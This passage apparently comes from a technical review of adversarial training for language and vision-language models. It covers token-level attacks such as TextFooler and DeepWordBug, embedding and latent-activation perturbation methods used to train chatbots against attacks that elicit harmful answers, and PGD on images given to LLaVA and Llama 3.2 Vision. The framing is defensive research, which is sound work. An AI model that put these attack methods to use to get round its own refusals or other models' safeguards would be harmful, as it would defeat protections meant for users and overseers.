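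Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tong and colleagues, which found that Lp training can still make malware classifiers robust to attacks that produce real files. This makes sense if the ball contains most of the feasible changes, because a model that withstands the whole ball also withstands every feasible change inside it. But the model also has to withstand changes that no attacker could make, which may reduce its accuracy on ordinary files.

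### Why text has no small step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in a fixed list. Adding 0.03 to a token's number doesn't produce another token, and the next number may belong to an unrelated word, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens or characters. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of 10 substitutes, there are 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, versions to search.

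The model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. Many training methods therefore run PGD on the embeddings, for a few steps in an L2 ball, and then update the weights using the gradient at the perturbed embeddings. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps instead of using only the gradient from the last step.

The points in this ball rarely correspond to real text. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and its substitute "fine" has (0.6, 0.8). They are 0.89 apart, so a ball of radius 0.1 around "good" does not contain "fine". A method called ASCC instead searches all weighted averages of a word's synonyms, which include each synonym as well as mixtures that are not words.

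*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* compares these methods on film reviews. The first three attacks in the table replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. The last row shows a classifier trained on ready-made DeepWordBug examples.

| Training | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
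| PGD on embeddings | 88.2% | 33.7% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 24.5% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 33.6% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| DeepWordBug examples | 87.1% | 34.7% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 37.4% |

Adversarial training with PGD on embeddings lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, but it improved robustness to real text attacks by only 2 to 6 points, and those attacks still succeeded on most reviews. ASCC's more realistic perturbation set didn't help consistently, and against TextFooler it did worse than ordinary training. Training on altered text gave the largest gain, but mainly against the attack that had produced the examples.

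### From embeddings to hidden activations

Adversarial training for chatbots usually aims to stop attackers from getting harmful answers to requests the model should refuse. Searching at every training step for a wording that gets a harmful answer takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the request's embeddings instead. The attack changes the embeddings to make a harmful answer more likely, and training then updates the model's weights to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. A separate loss on ordinary requests keeps the model useful. They reported that this made five fairly small models more resistant to attacks that use real text, with a fraction of the computation.

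Latent adversarial training places the ball around a model's hidden activations, the numbers passed between its later layers. Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024, using PGD within an L2 ball at several layers. Perturbing later layers may let the attack produce harmful behaviour without finding an input that triggers it. They reported that the method resisted text attacks better than an earlier one that trained on adversarial text, and used far less computation.

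The budget is hard to interpret in both methods. A pixel limit of 8/255 means the same for every network, but the scale of activations differs between models and layers. Unless the design fixes that scale, a network could multiply its activations by ten in one layer and divide them by ten in the next. Perturbations within the same ball would then have a tenth of the effect, while the network's response to real text stayed the same. Tests with actual text attacks are therefore essential. The 2024 results come from small open models and the attacks of that time, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

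### Models that take both images and text

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the question. Pixel values can change gradually, so an attacker can use ordinary PGD on the image even though the text is made of discrete tokens.

A defender can train just the encoder. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues did this without labels, by minimising

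E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ],

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original. PGD looks for the change that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original output, and the weight update pulls it back. The new encoder's output stays close to what the language model already expects, so it can replace the old encoder without retraining the language model. The protection covers small pixel changes only. It does not cover a hostile question or a visible patch.

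Undefended models remain vulnerable. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on the images given to two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured their accuracy at answering questions. Both became less accurate, but Llama 3.2 Vision, which started with lower accuracy, lost less of it, especially at larger budgets. Fox and colleagues conclude that a good score on ordinary benchmarks does not necessarily mean a model is robust. The smaller drop does not establish that Llama 3.2 Vision is much safer, because a model that starts lower has less accuracy to lose, and PGD may have been less effective against its design.
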